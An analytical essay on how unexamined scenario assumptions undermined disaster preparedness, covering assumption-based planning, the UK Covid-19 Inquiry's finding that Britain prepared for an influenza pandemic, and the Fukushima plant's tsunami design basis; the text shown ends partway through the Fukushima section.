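# How unexamined scenario assumptions undid preparedness in public health, nuclear safety, finance, aviation and war

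## What a preparedness regime assumes, and how that can be studied

Disaster preparedness is the work that governments, companies and armed forces do in advance to reduce the harm from an epidemic, accident, attack or financial crash. They write plans, fill warehouses, train staff, make rules and build defences. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the guide that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issues to state and local planners, describes preparedness as a cycle in which officials plan, organise, equip, train and exercise, then evaluate the results and make corrections.

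Planners work from a particular picture of the coming event, because nobody can do all this for disasters in general. Sometimes the picture is wrong. Public health, nuclear power, banking, aviation and war all have cases where a wrong picture did great harm and enough of the record survives to trace how people came to rely on it.

### Why planners work from scenarios

The most obvious reason is money. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, acknowledges that preparation is expensive, that the event may never happen, and that politicians with limited funds are tempted to deal with immediate problems. They need some way to decide how much preparation is enough.

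A scenario lets them do that by turning a vague danger into quantities. A storekeeper can't work out what to order from "be ready for floods". The river-flood scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. If, say, 5,000 people have to leave their homes for those two weeks, they will need 70,000 nights of shelter and 210,000 meals. The response will also need generators with fuel for several weeks and radios for crews whose phones are dead. Crews can also rehearse specific tasks, such as opening the shelters without telephones.

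British officials call this kind of picture a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of a risk after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. According to the UK government's *About the National Risk Register*, its purpose is to keep planning proportionate, not to forecast the most likely event. The design basis of a nuclear plant, which is the set of events that engineers build it to withstand, serves a similar purpose. In both cases somebody has to decide which extremes are too unlikely to pay for, and everything the organisation buys afterwards depends on that decision.

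Planners have ways to rely less on scenarios. FEMA describes function-based planning, which starts from tasks common to most emergencies, and capabilities-based planning, which starts by asking whether a jurisdiction has the right people, training and equipment for such tasks. The UK government likewise keeps stockpiles and response teams for consequences that many risks share. This helps when an unexpected kind of event occurs, since a shelter is as useful after a fire as after a flood. It helps less with quantities, because planners still have to decide how many beds to provide, for how many nights and at how much notice, and those numbers depend on what event they assume. FEMA reports that some planners regard capabilities-based planning as a blend of scenario-based and function-based planning, which seems about right.

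Planners can also add scenarios, but each one takes time and money. FEMA's planners can write branches into a plan, such as one for a hurricane that moves up the coast and another for a hurricane that turns inland. The agency advises them to add branches only for important options.

### The founding scenario and the assumptions under it

A preparedness regime is the set of plans, stockpiles, rules, training, institutions and measures that a society or organisation keeps ready for a kind of disaster. Its founding scenario is the disaster its planners imagined and built it around. A scenario assumption is a condition that must hold for a measure to work, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

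A regime usually rests on one founding scenario and many scenario assumptions, most of them harmless, and the difficulty is finding the few that matter. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and they count it as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans. They applied this test to an Army concept for future battle, whose writers assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. This was not an important assumption, because the plan stayed the same if the Army fought alone. The writers also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the concept was in serious trouble if they were not.

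The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true. People in an organisation can argue endlessly over whether a statement is a fact or a judgment, and Dewar and colleagues expect the worst disruption from judgments that people have come to treat as "facts". In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that success most depends on "load-bearing", and tells planners to look for those that are also vulnerable to events.

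Planning also creates new assumptions. Dewar describes a firm that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. The firm now depends on the delivery of unfamiliar equipment, and perhaps on interest rates staying level for three years, neither of which had anything to do with the original threat. So a review of only a regime's founding scenario will miss some of the assumptions the regime depends on.

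Responders can correct some assumptions during an emergency. FEMA expects them to replace the assumptions in a plan with facts as they come in. They can revise a document that quickly, but they can hardly change a wall, a stockpile or a habit that staff have practised for ten years.

### Three kinds of error

Planners can anticipate the right kind of event but misjudge its size. A river may rise as they expected, but higher, faster or for longer than they planned for. If they overestimate the size, they overspend.

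They can also expect the wrong kind of event, so that harm arrives by a route their measures do not cover. This error is sometimes hard to distinguish from misjudging an event's size. A rough test is whether more of the same measure would have helped. For example, a taller flood wall would protect a town from a higher river but not from rain falling behind the wall.

A plan can also fail because planners were wrong about how people or systems would respond, even if the event matches the scenario exactly. FEMA points out that people may refuse to go to a shelter that will not take their pets, and that an evacuation plan written for car owners will not suit a district where most households have no car. A technical example would be a pumping station that draws its power from a substation on low ground, which the flood reaches first. Studying the hazard more closely does not uncover these errors,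 because they concern the response to it. FEMA's list of common planning mistakes includes inaccurate assumptions about resources and capabilities as well as about threats and hazards.

### A town and its flood wall

Suppose a town stands on a river. The bank is three metres above the normal water level, and the worst flood anyone remembers reached four and a half. The council builds a wall to five metres. It also sets up a small preparedness regime with an upstream gauge, a siren, an evacuation plan that needs six hours' notice, some shelters and a yearly drill. The founding scenario is that the river rises slowly after days of rain in the hills.

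If the river one day reaches five and a half metres, the wall will be too low. It will delay the flooding by some hours, but a taller wall would have kept the streets dry.

Suppose instead that a thunderstorm stalls over the town while the river is low. Water collects in a dip under the railway, a kilometre from the bank, as it always has in such storms. The wall has no effect on flooding there, although the council could have spent the money on drains.

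The same storm does more harm near the river. Rain used to run down the streets and over the bank, but the wall now blocks that path, and the two pipes through it carry only one cubic metre a second in total. If two square kilometres of town drain this way, 60 millimetres of rain fall in three hours, and half of it runs off, 60,000 cubic metres of water reach the wall and the pipes remove about 11,000. The remaining 49,000 cover the ten lowest hectares to an average depth of half a metre. Without the wall, this water would have drained into the river, so the wall is harmful in this part of town. Outlets with about five and a half times the capacity would have prevented the flood without making the wall any higher.

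The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Hydrologic Analysis of Interior Areas* (1987) is a manual for dealing with this mechanism, which engineers know well. The Corps warns that a wall or levee often worsens flooding from rain on the protected side by blocking drainage outlets. People who once faced slow river floods may now face sudden local ones with less warning, and in an extreme case the danger can equal or exceed what it was without the levee. If the river is higher than the water inside, pipes cannot drain by gravity, and the town needs pumps or a basin to hold the water. The wall is harder to judge in that case because it is also keeping the river out, so whether it helps depends on whether the trapped rainwater is deeper than the river water would have been.

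Most of the rest of the regime also does badly in the thunderstorm. The upstream gauge reads normal, so nobody sounds the siren. Evacuation takes six hours, but the flood takes three. If the yearly drill has taught residents to wait for the siren, it now does harm. The town has several layers of protection, but the council derived most of them from one scenario, so they fail together. The shelters are an exception because they work equally well whether the flood comes from rain or from the river.

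The type of error therefore doesn't determine how each measure will perform. One wrong guess about the kind of flood left the town with a wall that was irrelevant in one district and harmful in another, and with shelters that still worked. Someone assessing the regime has to ask what each measure needs in order to work. After a disaster, people are drawn to the conclusion that the measures were too weak, because it requires the least rethinking. If the council concluded this after the thunderstorm, it would raise the wall to six metres, and the same streets would flood again in the next storm.

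### Assumptions nobody noticed, and assumptions people kept

There may have been only two pipes because nobody thought about rain. Or an engineer may have raised it at a council meeting and priced a set of pumps, and the council, after some argument, voted to put them off until it had paid for the wall. The water in the street is just as deep either way, but failing to consider rain is a different mistake from deciding to delay the pumps.

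Dewar and colleagues divide explicit and implicit assumptions into two types each. An explicit assumption is directed if a higher authority tells planners to make it, such as that NATO will still exist in fifteen years, or elected if the planners choose it themselves, such as that no major nuclear exchange will take place. An implicit assumption is unrecognised if nobody has noticed it, or suppressed if planners have noticed it but leave it unstated. The Army's planners, for example, did not state their assumption that the United States would still have a separate Army fifteen years on.

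Planners often keep assumptions knowingly, because planning consists largely of deciding what to leave out. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army concept, 15 of them stated openly in the documents. A single concept is weak evidence of how common such assumptions are in general. It also gives some support to looking for hidden assumptions instead, because among the examples the researchers printed, only implicit ones were arguably important by their definition.

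Planners who overlook an assumption have not searched well enough, and a better search can fix that. Dewar suggests showing outsiders a list introduced as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites a newcomer to add an obvious one that is missing. In late 2000 Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue without a break. The planner was taken aback but agreed that it would be prudent to think through a downturn, and the market turned before the company had finished doing so.

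More searching would not have helped the council that voted against pumps, because it had already found the problem. The useful questions in that case are who decided, on what evidence, and what would have changed their minds. Dewar and colleagues make planners responsible for identifying the foreseeable changes that could threaten a plan, and leaders responsible for choosing which of the proposed responses to adopt. The council's vote may even have been reasonable. If such storms are rare and pumps are expensive, it may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky. A council that kept the assumption and did nothing to guard against being wrong is easier to fault. Dewar's method includes signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is weakening, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For the town, a signpost might be pipes that run full in ordinary rain, and a hedge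 might be a standing contract to hire pumps.

Dewar observes that assumptions that were once explicit get buried in an organisation's standard procedures and culture, and may become impossible to challenge because everyone accepts them. Twenty years after the vote, the town's engineers may know two pipes only as the local standard. A historian would then have to say that the council that voted kept the assumption knowingly and that its successors never saw it.

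### Kinds of evidence

The final text of a plan seldom shows which of these things happened, so researchers need other evidence. Official inquiries can often compel documents and sworn testimony, which Hallett notes most expert commissions cannot do, but their members already know the outcome, and hindsight bias makes the event look more foreseeable. Historians can read what planners wrote beforehand, though the files have gaps and historians cannot rerun a war to test their explanations. Exercises show how people and systems behave before the real event, but only within the scenario the organisers chose. Statistical comparisons between countries include successes as well as failures, but they rely on crude measures, and countries differ in many ways at once. A backtest, which compares past forecasts with what then happened, gives the clearest score, but it needs many forecasts, and rare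 disasters supply few. Analysts can use a stress test to calculate the losses from an adverse scenario before they occur, though the result is only as good as the scenario and the model. Experimenters can isolate a single cause, usually in settings unlike a ministry or a trading floor. Organisational researchers can trace how people inside an institution come to hold on to an assumption, but they tend to study few institutions, often picked because something went wrong there.

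## The UK's influenza-based pandemic plan, as the Covid-19 Inquiry found it

By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. Before the pandemic, many people in Britain and abroad had thought the UK was one of the best prepared countries in the world, and it had scored well on an international index of health security. Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in July 2024 that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

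Her team collected more than 200 witness statements, disclosed over 18,000 documents to the inquiry's participants, and called 68 witnesses to hearings in June and July 2023. The most valuable documents are the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, which the government had classified. Officials wrote them before Covid-19 appeared, so hindsight can't have influenced them. The testimony needs more care, because former ministers and officials were explaining a disaster that had happened while they were in office. Matt Hancock, for example, called the pandemic strategy "woefully inadequate", but as health secretary he had been responsible for it for eighteen months when the virus arrived.

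### Two scenarios for all new diseases

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled these assessments. It grouped similar risks and chose one reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each group. Each scenario had to be informative about the consequences of the whole group and likely enough. In 2014 and 2016 the secretariat left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

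The health department designed the disease scenarios, and for new infections it had only two. One was an influenza pandemic. The other, which officials called an emerging infectious disease, stood for everything else. The figures that Hallett gives for them are very far apart:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Emerging infectious disease: deaths | Emerging infectious disease: people ill |
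|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 officials estimated that an influenza pandemic would cause 820,000 deaths, assuming that half the population, or 32.8 million people, would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die. The calculation did not account for anything the government might do to slow the disease. Officials acknowledged this in the assessments, explaining that the effect of countermeasures would depend on the virus and was hard to predict.

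The other set of figures came from SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them. In February 2013 the government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised that a new outbreak of this sort was likely, but that it could otherwise offer "no estimate of likelihood or impact". The health department still based the scenario on SARS alone. Hallett calls this a significant error, because the scenario implied that a disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

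Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. Its virus is closely related to the SARS virus, but many infected people have no symptoms, as with influenza, so cases are much harder to find and isolate than SARS cases. Even with lockdowns and vaccines, its UK death toll was more than a thousand times the 200 deaths in the 2019 scenario.

The scenarios also differed in their assumptions about the response. The influenza figures left out countermeasures altogether, whereas the 2019 emerging-disease scenario was based on the assumption that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The figure of 200 deaths therefore depended partly on tracing working. Health agencies, meanwhile, kept a tracing system suited to outbreaks of about that size. The reasoning was circular, because the expectation of a small outbreak relied on successful tracing and also made a small tracing system seem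 sufficient.

Health is a devolved matter, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could each have spotted the gap, but all three relied on the UK assessment. Scottish officials substituted Scottish population figures. Welsh ministers used the UK version, and Northern Ireland did the same.

These documents would have reassured anyone worried about a coronavirus, because officials repeatedly wrote between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, but the government never produced it. Her team received only an interim SARS plan written by the Health Protection Agency in 2003 and a 2014 plan, marked as internal by Public Health England, for MERS, a deadlier coronavirus first identified in Saudi Arabia. She is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan for either disease ever existed. Even if one did, a plan that the government could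 not find after repeated requests would have been of little use in January 2020.

### Five flaws in the assessment

Hallett names the reliance on a single pandemic-scale scenario as one of five flaws in the government's approach to risk. She also found that officials planned to deal with the impact of a disease and gave little thought to preventing its spread. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had complained to the prime minister that departments used the national risk assessment "fairly effectively" for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for deciding how to prevent them. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice the following year.

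Officials mostly assessed emergencies one at a time and did not consider what harm the response itself might do. As a result, nobody had estimated the likely cost of a lockdown before the first one, which contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Officials also paid little attention to long-term weaknesses such as poverty and poor general health, and tended to define vulnerable people by age and medical condition alone.

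The remaining flaw is that the assessors did not connect the risk to what the country was able to do. The same virus poses a smaller risk to a country that can test, trace and isolate people in large numbers, so an assessor who ignores capabilities will misjudge the risk as well as the response. This flaw is hard to separate from the narrow scenario and the neglect of prevention, since both gave officials a reason not to build a testing system.

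Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, wrote in 2010 that she was uneasy about reasonable worst-case scenarios because people might take them for predictions. After her review, the health department published a new strategy calling for plans that would suit a wide range of scenarios, but Hallett considered its descriptions of mild, moderate and severe pandemics too vague to be useful.

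No outside body had reviewed the risk assessment before January 2021, when the secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to do so. The academy recommended a range of scenarios for every risk. It also advised the government to set priorities mainly by impact and readiness, because likelihood is hard to estimate. The academy's advice agrees with Hine, but it is weaker evidence that officials should have known better, because by 2021 the pandemic had shown which scenario was missing.

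### Why nobody planned to test and trace at scale

The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of November 2011, which followed Hine's review, was still the country's only pandemic strategy in January 2020, and nobody had updated it. The Department of Health assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread and that neither the country where it emerged nor the UK could stop it, and it did not expect local measures to buy time. It therefore told planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal as far as possible, and would use legal restrictions only as a last resort.

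If nobody can stop a virus, there is little reason to find every person who has it, and testing a sample is enough to learn what is circulating. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England from 2012 to 2020, testified that the agency tested for surveillance and research and never planned to do mass testing or tracing. For dangerous imported diseases, it called a few hundred cases "large scale". After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, the NHS opened four treatment centres for airborne diseases of this kind, with eight beds in total. In January 2017, Public Health England told government modellers that laboratories might run short in a future outbreak. It was confident it had done everything possible about this, and thought it was unlikely to use private laboratories.

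Officials had noticed that they had no way to isolate large numbers of people. In September 2016 members of the health department's board recognised that there would be "significant issues" if they had to track or quarantine thousands. The department had a project to study how East Asian countries did it, but put the project on hold after reviewing its workload and had not restarted it by 2020. The lack of mass testing, by contrast, looks mostly like an assumption that officials had not noticed.

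When Covid-19 arrived, the government abandoned the 2011 strategy instead of adapting it, and had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that lockdown was an intervention "contrived in real time", with no guidelines on when to use it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve.

Hancock argued that the belief that a pandemic's spread could not be stopped did far more damage than the choice to plan for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but his argument has some merit. A government that followed the strategy would have accepted a huge number of deaths from influenza too, and in Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal of an influenza pandemic, officials found that their plans were insufficient even for influenza.

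The two errors are connected, though, because the assumption that containment was futile came with the choice of influenza as the regime's founding scenario. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves contact tracers very little time, and manufacturers already know how to make vaccines against it. Giving up on containment is therefore easier to defend for influenza than for a slower virus with no vaccine. The department applied a belief that was plausible for influenza to pandemics in general, reasoning that a country "ready for flu" was "ready for anything".

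### The officials' defence

Hallett accepts much of the officials' defence. She agrees that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk, and that experts throughout the Western world advised governments accordingly. Past outbreaks supported that advice. In her table of them, influenza caused every respiratory pandemic from 1918 to 2009, although a coronavirus may have caused the one that began in 1889.

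Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, testified that it "did not realistically have the capacity" to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. She said its approach was to use risk assessment to identify useful capabilities and then adapt them quickly to whatever happened. This is a persuasive reason for not writing twenty scenarios, but a less persuasive one for not writing a third, about a disease other than influenza that spreads as widely. Officials can also only adapt capabilities that already exist, and which ones existed depended on the scenarios.

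Several witnesses and departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen from past experience. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even on the scale of a pandemic. Some evidence for her view predates Covid-19, so it doesn't rest only on hindsight. In 2017 the World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that most urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic. British planners could therefore have read about the possibility in a public document, although the lists don't show that anyone ranked a coronavirus above influenza, which the WHO left out because vaccines already existed.

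The defence is stronger on lockdowns. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, testified that as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for an entire population to stay at home for months. He said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it in 2020.

### South Korea after MERS

Some countries had prepared to contain a coronavirus. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS from the Middle East to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards the country added spare beds for isolation and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it detected Covid-19 cases and rapidly isolated people who might pass the virus on. Christopher Wormald, the UK health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that South Korea could contain much larger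 outbreaks of dangerous diseases than Britain could, and called this "the key difference".

After Exercise Alice, a 2016 rehearsal of a MERS outbreak, British officials were supposed to write a briefing on the South Korean response, but they never did. In September 2020 the department conceded that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood Asian countries' responses.

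The comparison with South Korea and Taiwan is suggestive, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the rest of the Module 1 findings. Hallett's account of what the two countries built comes almost entirely from the witness statement of Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018. Hunt is more believable because he was criticising preparations he had overseen, but he is not a specialist on either country.

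The countries also differed in many other ways. The NHS ran at full capacity every winter and was short of staff, so the UK would have had few spare beds whatever scenario it planned for. The UK also entered 2020 with high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, which made its population more vulnerable. South Korean officials had managed a serious outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, less than five years earlier, while the UK had only ever recorded five cases. Taiwan restricted international travel early, as well as testing and quarantining people, and it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

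South Korea may also have been lucky. It too had prepared for something like its last outbreak, and the next pandemic happened to be caused by another coronavirus. Its laboratories and isolation beds would have helped somewhat against influenza, but it might have looked less far-sighted if the next virus had spread too fast for its contact tracers to keep up.

### What replaced the plan

The UK government added more general pandemic scenarios to its classified assessment in 2022 and published its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* in March 2026. In it, the governments of all four UK nations commit to preparing for diseases that spread by any of five main routes: respiratory, oral, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. They also aim to contain early cases, which the 2011 strategy described as almost certainly impossible. They plan to hold equipment, skilled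 staff and infrastructure that they can adapt to different pathogens and expand quickly. They accept that they will sometimes respond early and on a large scale to an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic. The strategy draws on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a national exercise whose organisers deliberately chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics.

Sorting diseases by route of transmission helps to close the old gap, because planners now have a reason to consider influenza, SARS and Covid-19 together, as all three spread by the respiratory route. But the route does not determine whether a disease can be contained, so the commitment to attempt containment probably matters more.

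The main planning figures have hardly changed since the 2011 strategy. The UK government repeats the reasonable worst case from its 2025 risk register, in which a respiratory pandemic makes half the population ill, puts 1.34 million people in hospital and kills 840,000. About one in forty of those who fall ill would die, as in the 2011 strategy. However, the scenario now covers respiratory pandemics in general, and the government says openly that it is unmitigated.

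The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over much of Public Health England's work, has also kept the method. In June 2026 it published its first overall assessment of health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2026), which gives every hazard its own reasonable worst-case scenario. In its announcement, UKHSA stresses that these scenarios are "not a prediction", which addresses Hine's worry from sixteen years earlier. According to The Star's *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026), the influenza scenario has several waves and causes symptoms in more than half the population. Pulse Today, a news site for health professionals, reports that a novel coronavirus now has its own scenario, in which a global pandemic overwhelms health services.

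This closes the gap in planning that Covid-19 exposed, though it is also the scenario that everyone now remembers. Hallett and the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised the government to give likelihood less weight, but UKHSA ranked respiratory pandemics highest partly for their likelihood and "repeated historical precedence", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR*. Historical precedent had also led officials to concentrate on influenza. UKHSA describes its findings as not prescriptive, so other parts of government will have to decide whether to build anything in response.

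### How many deaths better planning could have prevented

Hallett writes that if the UK had been better prepared, some of the human and financial cost "may have been avoided", but she does not estimate how much. The documents support most of the steps to this conclusion. Officials expected containment to fail, they had no system for testing and tracing at scale, and the government had to create one during the emergency. The last step, that having a system earlier would have meant fewer deaths, is a counterfactual that the Inquiry could not settle by compelling documents.

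Ministers would have had to use such a system early, and the public would have had to cooperate with it. Its effect would also have depended on whether tracing could bring the average number of people infected by each case below one. Suppose new infections double every four days and tracers can handle 200 cases a day. If their work does nothing to slow the spread, giving them ten times the capacity only postpones the day they are overwhelmed by about 13 days. But if they find contacts quickly enough to bring the average below one, the outbreak shrinks and they are never overwhelmed. The number of deaths avoided could therefore be modest or enormous, depending on details such as how many contacts would have stayed at home in February and March 2020, which nobody could have recorded in a document written before the pandemic.

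## The Fukushima inquiries and the tsunami the plant was designed for

The engineers who designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, based their design on a single tsunami height of 3.122 metres. On 11 March 2011 a wave about four times as high struck the plant, and three reactors melted down. The effect better preparation would have had is easier to judge here than for Covid-19, because the same tsunami reached three other nuclear plants and all of them shut down safely.

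### From a wave height to a power station

A plant's design basis states how severe an earthquake, storm or flood the plant must withstand. Engineers use the flood height to decide how high the ground must be, where the pumps can stand and which doors must be watertight. The flood height also affects training, since operators have little reason to rehearse for water in a room that should stay dry.

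The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, traces these choices in the second technical volume of *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The natural ground stood 30 to 35 metres above the local datum, which is about 0.7 metres below mean sea level. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6. The IAEA considers that TEPCO did this mainly to make it cheaper to pump seawater up to the reactors, though it also gave the buildings a firmer foundation. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres.

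The plant was designed for a tsunami that raised the sea to 3.122 metres, which would have left the pumps almost a metre above the water and the main buildings nearly seven. The figure was precise because it measured one past wave, the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake, which a tide gauge had recorded at Onahama, a port 50 kilometres to the south. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, object that nobody can estimate a flood to the nearest millimetre even today.

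Most of the emergency diesel generators were in basements. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that the designers put generators and batteries low in the buildings to protect them from earthquakes. This made the plant more vulnerable to flooding. Safety experts told Acton and Hibbs that generators on higher ground would have been just as safe in an earthquake if they stood on a suitable platform, so the added vulnerability was avoidable.

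Underestimating a flood is also more dangerous than underestimating an earthquake. The 2011 shaking exceeded even the revised design values at three of the six units, yet the IAEA found no serious effect on safety, because Japanese engineers had built in generous margins. Floodwater, by contrast, does almost no harm until it reaches a doorway or a vent, and then a few more centimetres can be disastrous.

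### How one flood defeated the backups

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. The earthquake had cut outside power, so the diesel generators started, as designed. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later and flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4 to a depth of 1.5 to 5.5 metres, according to TEPCO's interim *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* of December 2011.

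The plant had spares for most of its important equipment, but the tsunami reached nearly all of them. It wrecked the seawater pumps, which carried heat from the reactors to the sea and cooled most of the generators. Only one of the thirteen generators survived. In Units 1, 2 and 4 the batteries also failed, so operators lost their instruments. Power trucks were little help because the flood had left almost no working switchgear to connect them to.

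Backup equipment protects a plant well when each piece fails for unrelated reasons. If two generators each fail to start once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in ten thousand attempts. But if both are in a basement that floods, they will fail together, and a third generator there would fail too.

TEPCO had prepared for several failures at once. Between 1994 and 2002 it added ways to inject water from other systems, stronger vents, and cables for drawing power from a neighbouring unit. The cables were useful only if that unit still had power. The IAEA notes that most safety assessments treated shared equipment as extra protection because analysts assumed an accident would affect only one unit.

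### Estimates of the wave, from 1966 to 2011

TEPCO recalculated the tsunami several times. The IAEA and TEPCO give these results:

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height above datum, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as measured at Onahama | 3.122 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| Spring 2008 | Trial run with a large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 in front of the reactors, up to 15.7 at the southern end of the site |
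| From December 2008 | Trial run with a model of the earthquake of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 near the shore, with flooding to 11.5 to 15.5 around Units 1 to 4 |

TEPCO combined the results from the civil engineers' method into a range of 5.4 to 6.1 metres. It raised the seawater pumps or their motors in response, but acted on no other new figures. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither requested nor reviewed the calculations, and the licence still gave 3.122 metres on the day of the accident.

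The civil engineers divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and based the earthquake for each on the historical record. Users then varied the position, depth and angle of the fault to find the highest wave. TEPCO ran 145 simulations in 2002, and the highest wave came from a repeat of a 1938 earthquake, whose magnitude TEPCO rounded up from 7.9 to 8. The method dealt carefully with uncertainty about known earthquakes, but more simulations would not have produced a large earthquake in the deep trench opposite the plant, because nobody had a record of one there and the method therefore included no source in the trench.

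In July 2002, five months after the method appeared, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a different view, that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso in the south, including off Fukushima. The government's disaster council did not adopt this view in its 2006 report on the trench, which covered only earthquakes that had occurred repeatedly.

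A few centuries of records are a poor guide to rare events. Acton and Hibbs cite sediment studies suggesting that massive tsunamis flooded the wider region about once every thousand years. If such events occur at random, a 400-year record has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. A plant that runs for forty years still has about a 4% chance of experiencing one.

According to the IAEA, engineers elsewhere compensated for short earthquake records by assuming an earthquake larger than any recorded, placing it at the point nearest the plant, and using evidence from similar regions. The Pacific belt that includes the Japan Trench had produced earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960 and 9.2 in Alaska in 1964. TEPCO's designers planned for the height of the Chilean tsunami after it had crossed the Pacific, but did not allow for a similar earthquake off Japan's own coast.

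Older evidence from Japan itself also included the Jogan earthquake and tsunami of 869, which Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out are listed in a 1974 catalogue that cites 19 earlier studies. When TEPCO ran a simulation with a Jogan model, the waves stayed below the main buildings but were more than twice as high as the ground under the seawater pumps, so even this milder result was a serious warning. The company looked for Jogan sediment at five places along the coast and found it only at the two northern ones, which it took as a reason for more research. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a Japanese seismologist who was not surprised by the lack of traces near the plant, because a high cliff used to stand there.

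### What TEPCO did with the 15.7-metre result

The Headquarters had not specified a fault model, so TEPCO used the model of an 1896 earthquake off Sanriku, more than 100 kilometres to the north, and moved it south. Acton and Hibbs link the 2008 work to the earthquake of 869 instead, but they wrote before the IAEA published its fuller account.

The best evidence on what happened next is testimony from criminal and civil cases, set out in Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a review published ten years after the accident. TEPCO's tsunami specialists had begun studying a sea wall and a breakwater. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question and to keep the existing design heights until it answered. Makoto Takao, one of the specialists, testified that he "lost heart". His group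 manager saw the decision as "buying time". Another manager told prosecutors that he had thought defences against 15.7 metres unrealistic, but admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for this.

In 2009 the specialists proposed a team from several departments to work on countermeasures. The company had sent the question of the water level out for study the year before, so the level was still undetermined, and a colleague replied that nobody could ask busy manufacturers to design for it.

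The designers may not have considered a great earthquake off Fukushima in 1966. By the summer of 2008, TEPCO's managers had a calculation for such an earthquake but kept the old assumption.

TEPCO's defence is that its 2008 tsunami calculation was hypothetical. The accepted method included no tsunami source off Fukushima, and nobody had agreed on a model for one. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had assumed "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". Its managers could also point out that other Japanese institutions had omitted a source there, and that Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible in the Japan Trench. The actual earthquake matched neither trial calculation, since it ruptured an area about 500 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide.

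These points have some force. Although the 15.7-metre figure looks prophetic, it applied to the southern end of the site. In front of Units 1 to 4 the simulation gave at most 9.3 metres, well below the real wave. But the points justify the delay in building a huge sea wall better than they justify the lack of any interim protection. Watertight doors and a generator uphill would have helped against many possible waves, and TEPCO could have installed them without an exact model of the tsunami's source.

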